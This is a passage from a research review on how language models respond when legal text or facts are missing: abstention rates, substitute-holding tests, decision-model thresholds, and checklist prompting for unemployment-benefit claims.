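| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 49.0 | 11.4 | 44.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3 | 0.5 | 36.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 6.7 | 87.7 | 73.7 |

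Without documents, reasoning lowered abstention by an average of 14 points across the 13 models. With related but insufficient documents, which is closer to a failed legal search, average abstention hardly changed, because it rose by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 in the other seven.

Qwen3 30B-A3B abstained more with reasoning here, but in the Korean test the thinking version of the same-sized model was less likely to identify the missing statute. Although the model versions and tasks differ, the contrast makes it hard to say whether reasoning helps or hurts even this one model's ability to notice missing information.

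Many of the lost abstentions became *premise denials*, in which a model claims that the thing in the question doesn't exist. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour is "not a recognized item in the game" and so gives no points, when it actually gives four. Without documents, more than half of the abstentions lost with reasoning became premise denials. Thakur and colleagues count these denials as failures, and their findings on reasoning change under a more lenient rule that counts them as abstentions. The stricter rule suits law better, because a tenant who asks about a statute passed last month should not be told that it doesn't exist.

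The effect of more reasoning also varies across other tests. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that abstention in OpenAI's o4-mini fell only slightly, from 46.6 per cent at low reasoning effort to 45.4 per cent at high effort. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, more reasoning made GPT-5.4 models abstain less. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which removed text or images from the input, reasoning raised the share of inputs that models called insufficient from 3.7 to 8.4 per cent. Anyone choosing a reasoning setting for a legal AI system would have to test it on the model that system uses, with incomplete legal text.

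### Unrelated legal text

Jung and colleagues suspect that partial law leads models to recall rules from training, reason from those rules, and fail to detect that the text is incomplete. In the bankruptcy example, a model that learned in training that retirement pay is an estate claim would be unlikely to request Article 473.

Earlier research had suggested that text in the prompt can suppress a model's use of memory. The researchers therefore began each prompt with randomly chosen Chinese legal questions and answers that were not directly relevant to the Korean problem. With partial law, GPT-5's accuracy rose by up to 4.4 per cent at low reasoning effort but did not change meaningfully at minimal effort. Random strings of characters made almost no difference, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gain.

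This proves very little, because a gain of 4.4 points is fewer than five questions out of 107, in one model at one setting, and "up to" means it is the best result. Even if the gain is real, the Chinese text may have made GPT-5 more likely to ask for another statute without affecting its use of memory. The result is slight evidence against the idea that legal-looking text alone leads models to treat the law as complete, since that would have lowered the score. A better test of the memory explanation would use invented statutes, which no model could have memorized.

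### Can incomplete law be worse than none?

Kannan's *Reasoning Over Recall* reports almost the opposite problem, in which the retrieved text overrides what the model learned in training. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 239 American legal questions, first with no documents and then with retrieved statutes and rules but with the controlling court decision withheld. Accuracy fell from 87 to 78 per cent.

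The largest drop, 21 points, was on hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as evidence. The search could return the Federal Rules of Evidence, including Rule 803, which allows some hearsay, but not *Crawford v. Washington*, in which the Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars some of that evidence in criminal trials. According to Kannan, models applied *Crawford* from memory when they had no documents, but did not apply it when given Rule 803.

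The study deserves limited weight. It is a self-published preprint, and its 4,302 trials repeat the same 239 questions across three models, three prompts and two conditions. According to Kannan's *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"*, every prompt gave the model a judicial philosophy. One told it to interpret strictly by ordinary meaning and ignore intent or consequences, which encourages it to follow the text provided. That prompt produced the largest drop, up to 12.1 per cent, compared with as little as 3.8 per cent for a prompt that emphasised fairness and real-world effects. Models also had to give a verdict, so the study measures wrong answers, not failures to abstain.

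Incomplete law may not explain the drop on hearsay questions. If that drop averages 21 points across all 94 of them, it accounts for about eight of the nine points lost overall. The questions come from LegalBench, a public collection whose hearsay task asks only whether a piece of evidence *is* hearsay. *Crawford* concerns when hearsay is admissible, so it shouldn't affect the answer. If Kannan kept LegalBench's answers, retrieval may instead have caused errors by supplying Rule 803, which introduced exceptions that the question didn't ask about.

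Incomplete retrieval seems less harmful in German exam cases. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had models write full legal opinions on 81 public-law cases, with and without retrieved statutes. The reference solutions cite 52 provisions on average, but the facts mention only four. Even the best search found only 24 per cent of the needed provisions. Still, four of the seven models tested with retrieval improved significantly with at least one search method, though by no more than 4.1 points out of 100. Supplying about 91 per cent of the provisions raised all seven models' scores by 2 to 6 points.

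The small gains probably reflect how much German law the models already knew. Across 32 models, essay scores had a 0.92 correlation with the ability to recite statutes from memory. But the essay scores can't show whether a model supplied missing provisions from memory or invented them.

Incomplete legal text probably does the most harm when a model already knows the answer and the missing authority overrides the text it receives. Kannan's models scored 87 per cent before any search, so a search could raise their scores only a little but could lower them a lot. GPT-4o, however, could answer few of Chae and colleagues' fire-safety questions from memory, so even an imperfect search helped it.

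### Incomplete documents and abstention

Incomplete documents can also help a model abstain when it lacks an answer. Across all the models and reasoning settings in the Minecraft test, correct abstention rose from 17.1 per cent without documents to 56.4 per cent with related but insufficient ones. For example, a page that lists four kinds of horse armour makes it fairly obvious that copper is missing.

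Xie, Gopinath and colleagues found the reverse. When nine models could search Wikipedia, their average abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that drop, and the other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average. Many of these questions have a flaw that no document can fix. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state, and a search may return a page about one of them that seems to answer the question. *IRB* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that could identify a question's premise as false. They were more likely to answer anyway once they had retrieved text.

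The Minecraft result probably carries over best to legal gaps that the retrieved text reveals. The fire decree refers to Article 119, much as the wiki page lists every armour except copper, so retrieving it gives a model a reason to abstain that it wouldn't have without any documents. Rule 803 doesn't mention *Crawford*, so a model that retrieves only the rule gets a plausible answer and no sign that anything is missing.

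## What do models do when the right authority is replaced by a similar one?

Most models choose the wrong authority instead of reporting that the right one is missing. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) replaced the correct answer in lists of American court holdings with a similar holding and offered "none of these" as an option. Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of these questions. The most cautious of four "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text, did so in 30 per cent, but it also rejected many lists that contained the right holding.

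### The missing holding

A *holding* is the rule a court lays down when it applies the law to the facts of a case, and later litigants can rely on it. American judges often cite a case and summarise its holding in parentheses. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) uses these summaries to build CaseHOLD, a set of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question shows an excerpt from a court opinion with the summary removed, followed by five holdings that might fill the gap. One is the summary the judge wrote. The other four come from different citations and have similar wording, but near-duplicates are excluded. A law student answered 94 per cent correctly.

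The model isn't given the cited case. It has to infer why the judge cited it, using the excerpt and anything it learned about the case in training.

Demir gave each of the 5,314 questions in CaseHOLD's test set a sixth option, which states that none of the listed holdings is the one the case is cited for. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir also replaced the correct holding with the most similar holding from another question, which made the sixth option correct. Demir measured similarity with TF-IDF, which scores shared words much as the keyword formula BM25 does. The substitutes had an average similarity of 0.28 to the removed holding, so they were no closer in wording than CaseHOLD's own wrong options, which averaged 0.30.

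In the paper's example, a court cites *In re Bernal* when it declines to introduce, at a late stage, a remedy that in hindsight looks better for the appellant. Four of the holdings offered to the models concern the suppression of evidence, prison conditions, an award of benefits, and cases with no evidence. The substitute for the correct holding treats a remedy pursued too late like a claim raised too late. All six generative models chose the substitute, while three of the four decision models chose "none".

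The other four holdings deal with subjects that the excerpt doesn't mention, so elimination leaves the one about late remedies. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposed that models answer multiple-choice questions in roughly this way. But a lawyer who had never read *Bernal* might make the same choice, because nothing in the excerpt rules it out. Demir did not have people answer the altered questions, so it is unclear how many of these errors a careful reader could avoid.

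### Models that return probabilities

A *decision model* takes a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026 and calls the category "System One models". They are built on language models and cost much less to run, but they give no reasons. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, objects that if Jev marks a message as spam, the user can't tell which part of the message was responsible. A lawyer would have the same difficulty with a rejected citation.

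Demir's generative models also had to answer with a single option key. The table shows both types of error. Demir reports every column except the fourth, which follows from the other figures. The last column gives the cost of 1,000 original questions.

| Model | Altered questions: picked a holding | Unaltered: abstained needlessly | Unaltered: picked a wrong holding | Accuracy on original CaseHOLD | Cost |
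|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% | 13% | 78.3% | $0.035 |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 10% | 84.9% | $0.021 |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 12% | 88.1% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 24% | 72.2% | $0.058 |
| **Generative models** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 10% | 88.2% | $0.659 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 22% | 74.6% | $0.065 |
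| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 25% | 70.9% | $0.234 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 22% | 77.6% | $0.077 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 24% | 75.2% | $0.066 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 31% | 67.4% | $0.084 |

Finding the right holding and noticing its absence are partly separate skills. Perplexity's pplx-decider and Gemini were almost equally accurate on the original questions, but pplx-decider picked a holding in 56.5 per cent of the altered ones, compared with 37.8 per cent for Gemini. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, chose "none" in only 14 per cent of the altered questions, slightly below the 17 per cent expected from random guessing among the six options.

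Jev has the lowest rate of wrong picks on altered questions, but this makes it look safer than it is, because the low rate comes mainly from how readily it abstains. When the right holding was available, Jev picked a wrong one more often than Gemini did. Over all 5,314 questions, Jev chose a wrong holding about 18 per cent of the time and Gemini about 19, while Jev abstained needlessly six times as often. On $d'$, a measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, Gemini scores about 2.0, pplx-decider 1.9 and Jev only 1.2.

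The problem also occurs in medicine. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of 23 models became less accurate when "none of the above" replaced the correct option in medical questions. Even on questions it had first answered correctly, Jev detected that the correct answer was missing in only about 70 per cent of cases.

### Setting a threshold for "none"

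A decision model's probabilities let the user choose how cautious it should be. Suppose it gives the substitute holding a probability of 0.45, "none" 0.35, and the other options a combined 0.20. By default, it picks the substitute. It would abstain if the user set a rule to do so whenever "none" reaches 0.30. But that rule would also discard a correct holding with a probability of 0.60 if "none" had 0.32. Lowering the threshold makes the system abstain more often when the correct holding is missing, but also when it is present.

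The trade-off is better for some models than for others. Demir measured it with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen altered question gets a higher probability of "none" than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Pplx-decider scored 0.887 and Jev 0.784.

At its own setting, pplx-decider recognised 43.5 per cent of the missing holdings and abstained needlessly on 1.8 per cent of the other questions. A different threshold raises these rates to 57.7 and 4.2 per cent, which adds about 240 recognised holdings and about 90 needless abstentions. Gemini recognised 62.2 per cent of the missing holdings with the same 4.2 per cent rate of needless abstention, and none of the four decision models recognises as many at that rate, whatever the threshold.

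Thresholds can do more on other tasks. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) removed the right answer from arithmetic questions, and Jev chose the rejection option in only 7 per cent of cases. A threshold set on separate questions raised this to 79 per cent, while accuracy on questions that included the right answer fell only from 99 to 97 per cent.

However, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that each option added to a question changed the odds Jev gave to the existing options. A threshold set on six holdings could therefore be wrong for a search that returns twenty provisions.

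Generative models can also state a confidence when prompted. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir had GPT-6 Luna rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On questions with no correct holding, the model still picked one 60 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 91. Abstaining whenever the rating fell below 90 removed many of the errors, but a developer needs questions with known answers to learn that the cut-off must be that high.

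### When two models must agree

Decision models are cheap enough that a developer can use one to check every answer from a generative model. Demir's *agreement gate* accepts an answer only when both models choose the same option, and sends the rest to a person. The table shows what happened to 3,720 questions when pplx-decider checked Gemini's answers.

| Outcome | Gemini alone | Gemini with the gate |
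|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Needless review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

A *needless review* is a question sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list. The gate halved the wrong citations and added about 1 per cent to the cost of running Gemini. It also helped GLM 5.3 Flash. With the gate, that model made wrong citations on 12.8 per cent of questions, fewer than Gemini alone, at about a ninth of Gemini's cost.

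In the row of correct outcomes, Demir counts a question as correct if the system flags it and no correct holding was on the list. This is reasonable, since a person does need to look at those questions, but it means that the system can name fewer correct holdings with the gate and still keep its score. The figures imply that Gemini named the right holding on about 59 per cent of all questions without the gate and on 56 per cent or less with it. With the gate, a lawyer would also have to look into at least 35 per cent of the questions, up from about 23 per cent.

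Answers that pass the gate are more reliable, but still not safe to file without review. Nearly one in four of the holdings that Gemini named by itself was wrong. With the gate, at least one in seven is still wrong, because the gate can't catch a mistake that both models make. In the *Bernal* example, any two of the generative models would have agreed on the wrong holding, so it would have passed the gate.

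Demir also tried a *veto*, which uses the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability of "none" passes a threshold. The user can adjust the threshold to choose how many reviews to accept, whereas the gate has only one setting.

### How much worse is a wrong citation?

Whether the gate is worth using depends on the harm that each error does. Demir scores a system by

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{wrong citations} + \text{needless reviews},$$

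where $k$ is the harm of a wrong citation relative to a needless review. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, 100 questions cost Gemini alone 5 × 18.4 + 3.0 = 95.0. With the gate, the cost is 5 × 9.4 + 12.7 = 59.7.

The table repeats the calculation for two other values of $k$ and adds a policy of using no model and sending every question to a person, which Demir's formula allows. About 69 per cent of those reviews would be unnecessary, because that share of questions has a correct holding.

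| Policy | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Gemini with the gate | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |
| A person reviews everything | 69 | 69 | 69 |

The gate does better than Gemini alone once a wrong citation is about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review, which it surely is in a court filing. But when a wrong citation is more than about six times as bad, the gate does worse than having a person check every question, so a stricter policy is necessary. Demir found that at $k = 10$ the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to review and reduces wrong citations to about 2 per cent or less.

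Demir knows of no measurement of $k$ for legal research, so these values are only illustrations. A law firm could probably justify a high value, since a wrong citation can lead to sanctions. The formula is less suited to a tenant without a lawyer, because there may be no one to do the review.

The results also depend on how often the right holding is missing, which was 31 per cent of the time by design. If it were missing 10 per cent of the time and the models behaved the same way, Gemini would make wrong citations on about 13 per cent of questions and Jev on about 14 per cent, which would reverse their order.

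### Training a small model to abstain

Many law firms can't send clients' documents to an outside service, so Demir tested whether a model that runs on a firm's own computer could learn the same behaviour. Demir trained two copies of Qwen3-8B. One was trained to match Jev's probabilities on 10,000 CaseHOLD questions, without seeing the correct answers, and the other was trained on the correct answers. Both training sets included questions with a missing holding.

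| Model | Accuracy | Altered questions: picked a holding | Unaltered: abstained needlessly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.658 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.777 |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.889 |
| Jev | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.784 |

The untrained model has the lowest rate of wrong picks in the study, but only because it answers "none" to most questions. Training it on Jev's probabilities made it closely match Jev, including Jev's excessive caution. The training also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 50 percentage points to 2.5, which is smaller than Jev's 5.6.

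Training on correct answers worked better. The resulting model picked more wrong holdings on altered questions, but it distinguished missing from present holdings about as well as pplx-decider. In the Korean experiment, further legal training made Qwen3-8B abstain less when the law was incomplete. Demir's model also abstained less after training, but it became much better at choosing when to abstain. This is probably because Demir's training questions included many whose right answer was "none", while statutes alone provide no practice in abstaining. Demir trained each version only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

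### Small models and short answers

Demir tested mostly small, cheap generative models, each with reasoning turned on at its lowest setting. Stronger models would probably do better. In the medical test *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol, a stronger general-purpose model, recognised 73.9 per cent of missing answers, compared with 53.9 per cent for Jev.

More reasoning helped in a related legal test, but models still missed many errors. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations in American court documents and showed models the text each one now pointed to. Models noticed 93 to 100 per cent of citations to an unrelated case, but in court opinions they noticed only 37 to 61 per cent of citations to the wrong page of the right case. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's rate from 48.5 to 59.8 per cent and slightly lowered its false alarms. In one error, GPT-5 accepted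 a citation for a quotation about reading statements in context, although the page it was shown discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. It wrongly claimed that the page "explicitly says" what it was cited for.

The form of Demir's question may also have encouraged wrong picks. Asking which holding the citing court gave suggests that one of the listed holdings is right, and only the sixth option indicates otherwise. A model that can answer only with an option key also can't give a partial answer, such as that the holding on late remedies looks closest but someone should check *Bernal*.

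Models may also have seen the court opinions in training. Gemini chose the right holding in 74.4 per cent of 406 original questions when given only the name and citation of the cited case, whereas guessing would give 20 per cent. But its accuracy fell only from 88.7 to 85.5 per cent when Demir replaced every case name and citation with an invented one, so it could usually answer correctly without recognising the case. Demir ran this check only on questions with a correct holding. Memory could matter more when the holding is missing, because a model that remembers what *Bernal* decided has a good reason to reject the substitute.

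### From holdings to statutes

The closest statutory parallel to Demir's test is a search that returns the Korean rule for measuring apartments when the question depends on Article 119. A model that picks the best available match will use the apartment rule. Demir's results make this error more plausible and suggest that a second model could catch some of these errors.

A wrong provision can be easier to detect than a wrong holding, however, because a retrieved provision normally comes with its number and heading. A model can notice that it isn't the Article 119 the fire decree refers to. CaseHOLD removes the case names from its options, so a model can't compare a holding's source with the citation in the excerpt. Demir's altered questions are more like hidden gaps. They also involve only one authority at a time, so they can't show what a model does when it has only one of two provisions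 it needs.

Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave decision models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated. In 153 cases the right answer was "none of the above", which Jev chose 37 per cent of the time, GPT-6 Luna Decisions 17 per cent and Liquid AI's d1 7 per cent. When Munot removed that option, the models' average confidence in the article they picked was between 0.83 and 0.87.

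These rates are much worse than Demir's, but no law was missing from the list. The models instead had to predict that a court would find no violation, which may be hard when the facts describe a serious complaint. Another of Munot's tests, which used encyclopedia passages, is more informative about substitution. When none of the passages supported an answer, the models always chose "none" if the passages were random, but only 79 to 88 per cent of the time if they came from the question's own list of wrong options.

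The percentages themselves can't be assumed to apply to statutes. Qwen3-8B abstained needlessly on 5.7 per cent of the Korean fire-safety questions when it had both provisions, but on 58.1 per cent of the CaseHOLD questions that contained the right holding.

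## How far do instructions and checklists improve abstention?

Instructing a model to defer when information is missing usually makes it defer far more often, but the model may also start deferring when it has enough information to decide. In a Stanford test on unemployment benefits, a step-by-step checklist avoided most of these unnecessary deferrals. The test supplied the relevant law and left out facts about the claimant, whereas a failed search leaves out law. The test can therefore show whether a model detects that its material doesn't support a decision, and whether instructions help. It provides much less evidence about missing provisions, because the checklist comes from the law that the model receives.

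### Complete law, incomplete facts

For *Learning When Not to Decide*, researchers worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them access to the guidance it uses to train the officials who decide claims. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance. In 139 of them, they left out one to four facts needed for the decision, so the right response is "inconclusive". The other 111 contain enough information to decide.

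The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. All four received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance, so differences in retrieval can't explain the results.

The ordinary prompt asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and didn't mention deferring. A second prompt told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to name the facts they needed. It also told them to check every statutory requirement, deadline and threshold, and to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify unless the question said otherwise. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. The researchers did not test NotebookLM with the second prompt.

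| System | Ordinary prompt: undecidable | Ordinary prompt: complete | Explicit instructions: undecidable | Explicit instructions: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 84 | 44 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 8 | 90 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 | 15 | 90 | 65 | 88 |
| GPT 5.2 | 30 | 85 | 90 | 68 |

With the ordinary prompt, models deferred more often when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2 deferred on 70 per cent of the questions that lacked four facts, compared with 30 per cent of all undecidable questions. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred on only 7 per cent of the questions that lacked one fact, and these questions are probably the closest parallel to a search that misses one provision. These rates may exaggerate the problem, since deferring arguably meant disobeying the request for a clear determination.

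Sonnet 4.5 answered "ineligible" on 94 of the 139 undecidable questions, when it should have deferred. None of the 139 contained a disqualifying fact. Apparently the model treated missing information about a requirement as evidence that the claimant didn't meet it. An official would ask for that information before deciding, although a claimant who can't prove they meet the requirement may well lose in the end.

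### What the instructions cost

The explicit instructions led GPT 5.2 to defer correctly on about 83 more undecidable questions but to answer about 19 fewer complete ones correctly. That tradeoff is good if a premature decision is about as harmful as a needless delay, but it would be less favorable for an office where most files are complete.

The study describes a general trade-off between deferring and deciding, but only GPT 5.2 shows it clearly. On complete questions, Gemini 3 lost two points, or about two questions, and Sonnet 4.5 gained six points. The assumption about availability and earnings may have helped, because it settled two issues that the questions often left open. The study doesn't separate needless deferrals from wrong decisions on complete questions, so the exact number of needless deferrals is unknown.

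Sonnet 4.5 had a different problem. It still decided more than half of the undecidable questions after the researchers told it not to. Other models, including all five in the Korean fire-safety test, have often ignored similar instructions. Demir also cites a legal study in which most models produced arguments even though the prompt told them to stop if there was no factual basis.

### The checklist applied to one claim

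An alternative, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes a model list what a decision requires before deciding. It divides the work among several *agents*, which here are separate calls to a model, each with its own instructions.

One of their sample claims involves a worker who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer said that the cut was permanent and blamed budget constraints. The usual local rate for the job is $32 to $38. Applied by hand to this claim, the procedure works roughly as follows:

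1. **Retrieve.** A planning step writes instructions suited to the question. The system then copies out every relevant passage of law and guidance in full, without drawing conclusions.
2. **List the requirements.** The first agent turns the passages into a checklist. The cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to it and not accepted the new terms. To judge whether it was unreasonable, an official has to consider the economic conditions, the employer's finances, whether the cut applied to everyone in the same class of workers, and whether those workers accepted it.
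3. **Match the facts.** The second agent marks each item as "satisfied", quoting the words that support it, or as "unaddressed". The claim gives the size of the cut, the local rate and the employer's reason. It doesn't mention the other workers or any objection. The agent then decides which of these gaps could change the outcome.
4. **Review.** The third agent checks the second one's work. It can reject a "satisfied" mark, or accept that a missing fact follows from the stated ones. Quitting within a week suggests that the worker rejected the new terms, but it doesn't establish that they objected.
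5. **Decide or defer.** If a critical gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists what is missing. Here an official would need to ask the employer who else took the cut, and ask the worker whether they objected.

A model that skipped the checklist might easily approve this claim, because the new wage is $7 below the bottom of the local range.

The researchers define the gap as

$$G = \{\, r \in R : r \text{ is not satisfied by the facts } F \,\},$$

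where $R$ is the set of requirements. The system should decide only when $G$ is empty. Read literally, this would also make it defer when the facts clearly show that a claimant fails a requirement. In practice SPEC got 90 per cent of ineligible claims right, so it must treat a failed requirement as settled.

Two further rules keep SPEC from being too cautious or too bold. Stated facts count as true unless another stated fact contradicts them, and failure to mention an event doesn't count as evidence that it never happened.

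### How much of the gain comes from the checklist?

SPEC got 89 per cent of both the undecidable and the complete questions right. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, so the fairest comparison is with that model under explicit instructions. With those instructions alone, Sonnet 4.5 correctly deferred on only 44 per cent of the undecidable questions and scored about one percentage point higher than SPEC on the complete ones.

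The researchers also tested SPEC with parts removed or merged.

| Version (all on Sonnet 4.5) | Undecidable | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions only | 44% | 90% |
| SPEC, one agent doing all three jobs | 75% | 83% |
| SPEC, listing and matching merged | 73% | 85% |
| SPEC, matching and review merged | 70% | 85% |
| SPEC, fixed instead of tailored prompts | 83% | 86% |
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |

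A single agent working through the whole checklist deferred correctly on 75 per cent of the undecidable questions. Most of the gain over plain instructions therefore doesn't depend on having three agents, although using three separate agents improved both scores. The researchers consider the reviewer the most important part, but the evidence for this is weak because the three merged versions differ by at most seven undecidable questions, which could easily be due to chance.

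Prompting methods that only make a model reason more reduced correct deferral in GPT 5.2. The researchers tested five, always with the explicit instructions, including *chain-of-thought*, in which the model works through a problem in steps, and *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of it argue. GPT 5.2 deferred correctly on 49 to 64 per cent of undecidable questions, down from 90 per cent with the instructions alone. It answered 76 to 87 per cent of complete questions correctly, up from 68 per cent. The researchers call these methods marginal improvements, but all five had lower overall accuracy than the instructions alone.

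Adding an instruction to look for gaps reversed the effect. Correct deferrals rose to between 84 and 96 per cent, and accuracy on complete questions fell to between 50 and 74 per cent. None of these combinations came close to SPEC on both kinds of question. Part of SPEC's advantage may come from the underlying model, though, because SPEC was more cautious on GPT 5.2 and more likely to decide on Gemini 3.

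### Would SPEC work as well elsewhere?

The same researchers wrote the questions, the explicit instructions and SPEC, using the same official guidance for all three. SPEC's rules are specific. For example, a requirement that involves a comparison needs actual numbers, and a mention of a contract doesn't establish a violation. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of questions for developing these rules, so some of them may fit this test better than they would fit new claims. The withheld facts are also completely missing, while real files contain vague statements and disputes about which facts matter.

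The researchers have released their questions and code, but they can't release the guidance, so outsiders can repeat only part of the experiment. No independent trial seems to have been published. The closest is a pilot described in Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, but there too, the lab and the department that developed the tool evaluated it.

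The researchers expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in practice, because another study found that officials sought more facts in 87 per cent of claims. Whether it would be larger depends on which system SPEC is compared with. If 87 per cent of claims were undecidable and the systems behaved as they did in the test, SPEC would still score 89 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 with explicit instructions would fall from 64 to about 50, widening SPEC's lead, but GPT 5.2 with explicit instructions would rise from 80 to about 87, cutting SPEC's lead from nine points to two. An office with that mix of claims might reasonably prefer the single prompt, which is cheaper to run.

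### Naming the missing fact

The Colorado study scored whether a system deferred, but didn't check whether it named the right missing fact. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests whether systems can do that. Its 58 complete legal questions and 144 versions with important information removed cover 24 American jurisdictions. Practising attorneys annotated them.

*Thomson* (2026) describes a similar test. In an example, a goat injures two farmhands. The question omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat, and the model should point out both omissions.

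Both tests use the F2 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged gaps that are real) with recall $R$ (the share of real gaps that the model flags):

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

The scoring formula gives more weight to recall, on the reasoning that overlooking a missing fact is worse than flagging a few unnecessary ones. None of the ten leading models in *InsufficiencyBench* scored above 0.46. The median recall was 0.44, and a model with that recall couldn't score above 0.50 even if it flagged no unnecessary facts.

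Some models hedged whether or not anything was missing, while others invented assumptions and answered without stating them. No model both handled the incomplete questions properly and answered the complete ones directly. Many of the deferrals in a high rate like SPEC's could therefore be requests for the wrong information.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in Chinese civil cases. The researchers first had students read the facts of real cases and write to a legal adviser from memory. Students without legal training included 68 per cent of the details that the outcome depended on, compared with 87 per cent for law students. The researchers then gave the incomplete letters to three models. GPT-5.4 explicitly stated that information was missing in 7 per cent of its replies, and the other two did so in 4 and 6 per cent.

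Those figures understate the models' performance, because another 27 to 35 per cent of replies discussed how the outcome would vary with the missing facts. For instance, one reply explained who would owe a worker's wages if the boss had hired him, and who would if a foreman had. This is close to what Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend, a narrower answer that states the condition under which it applies. Still, 34 to 41 per cent of replies predicted a verdict outright.

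For the main test, Zhang and colleagues built complete and incomplete consultations from 432 court judgments. They told ten models to predict the verdict if the facts were sufficient, and otherwise to ask one question. The best model, Claude Opus 5, correctly asked for more in 84 per cent of incomplete consultations but also asked needlessly in 39 per cent of complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had similar results. These models are from 2026, so the trade-off under instructions isn't limited to older models.

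A needless question does less harm in a conversation than a refusal, provided that the model eventually asks the right one. Agreement between the model's predicted verdicts and the court's was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 with no questions, 0.52 when it could ask up to three, and 0.65 with the complete facts. In dialogues constructed so that its questions missed the important facts, it scored 0.39, slightly worse than with no questions.

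### Instructions to rely on the supplied text

Two tests outside the Colorado setting more closely resemble a failed search because they leave gaps in the documents. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and passages to introduce six kinds of flaw, including missing information, contradictions and false premises. The prompt told models to answer from the supplied text or give a code for what was wrong with it. A refusal counted as correct only if it carried the right code.

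Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with single passages, at 73.0 per cent, but only 36.1 per cent when each question came with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score with several documents, at 47.4 per cent. Legal searches usually return several documents, so these lower scores are probably more relevant.

In this test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3 per cent of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60 per cent of the answerable questions. Those questions contained minor flaws that a competent reader should ignore, which is probably why GPT-4o was far more cautious here than in the Korean fire-safety test. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (a correlation of −0.78).

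Missing information was among the easiest flaws for models to label. But it was the correct label for only about a ninth of all single-passage questions, and models applied it to a quarter of them. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that models treat the label as a catch-all, so some of their apparent skill at spotting missing information comes from overusing it.

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that Chinese companies' systems had received in law, medicine and other fields. In 227 cases, the retrieved documents were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 42.7 per cent of these, the highest rate, and the lowest was 6.6 per cent.

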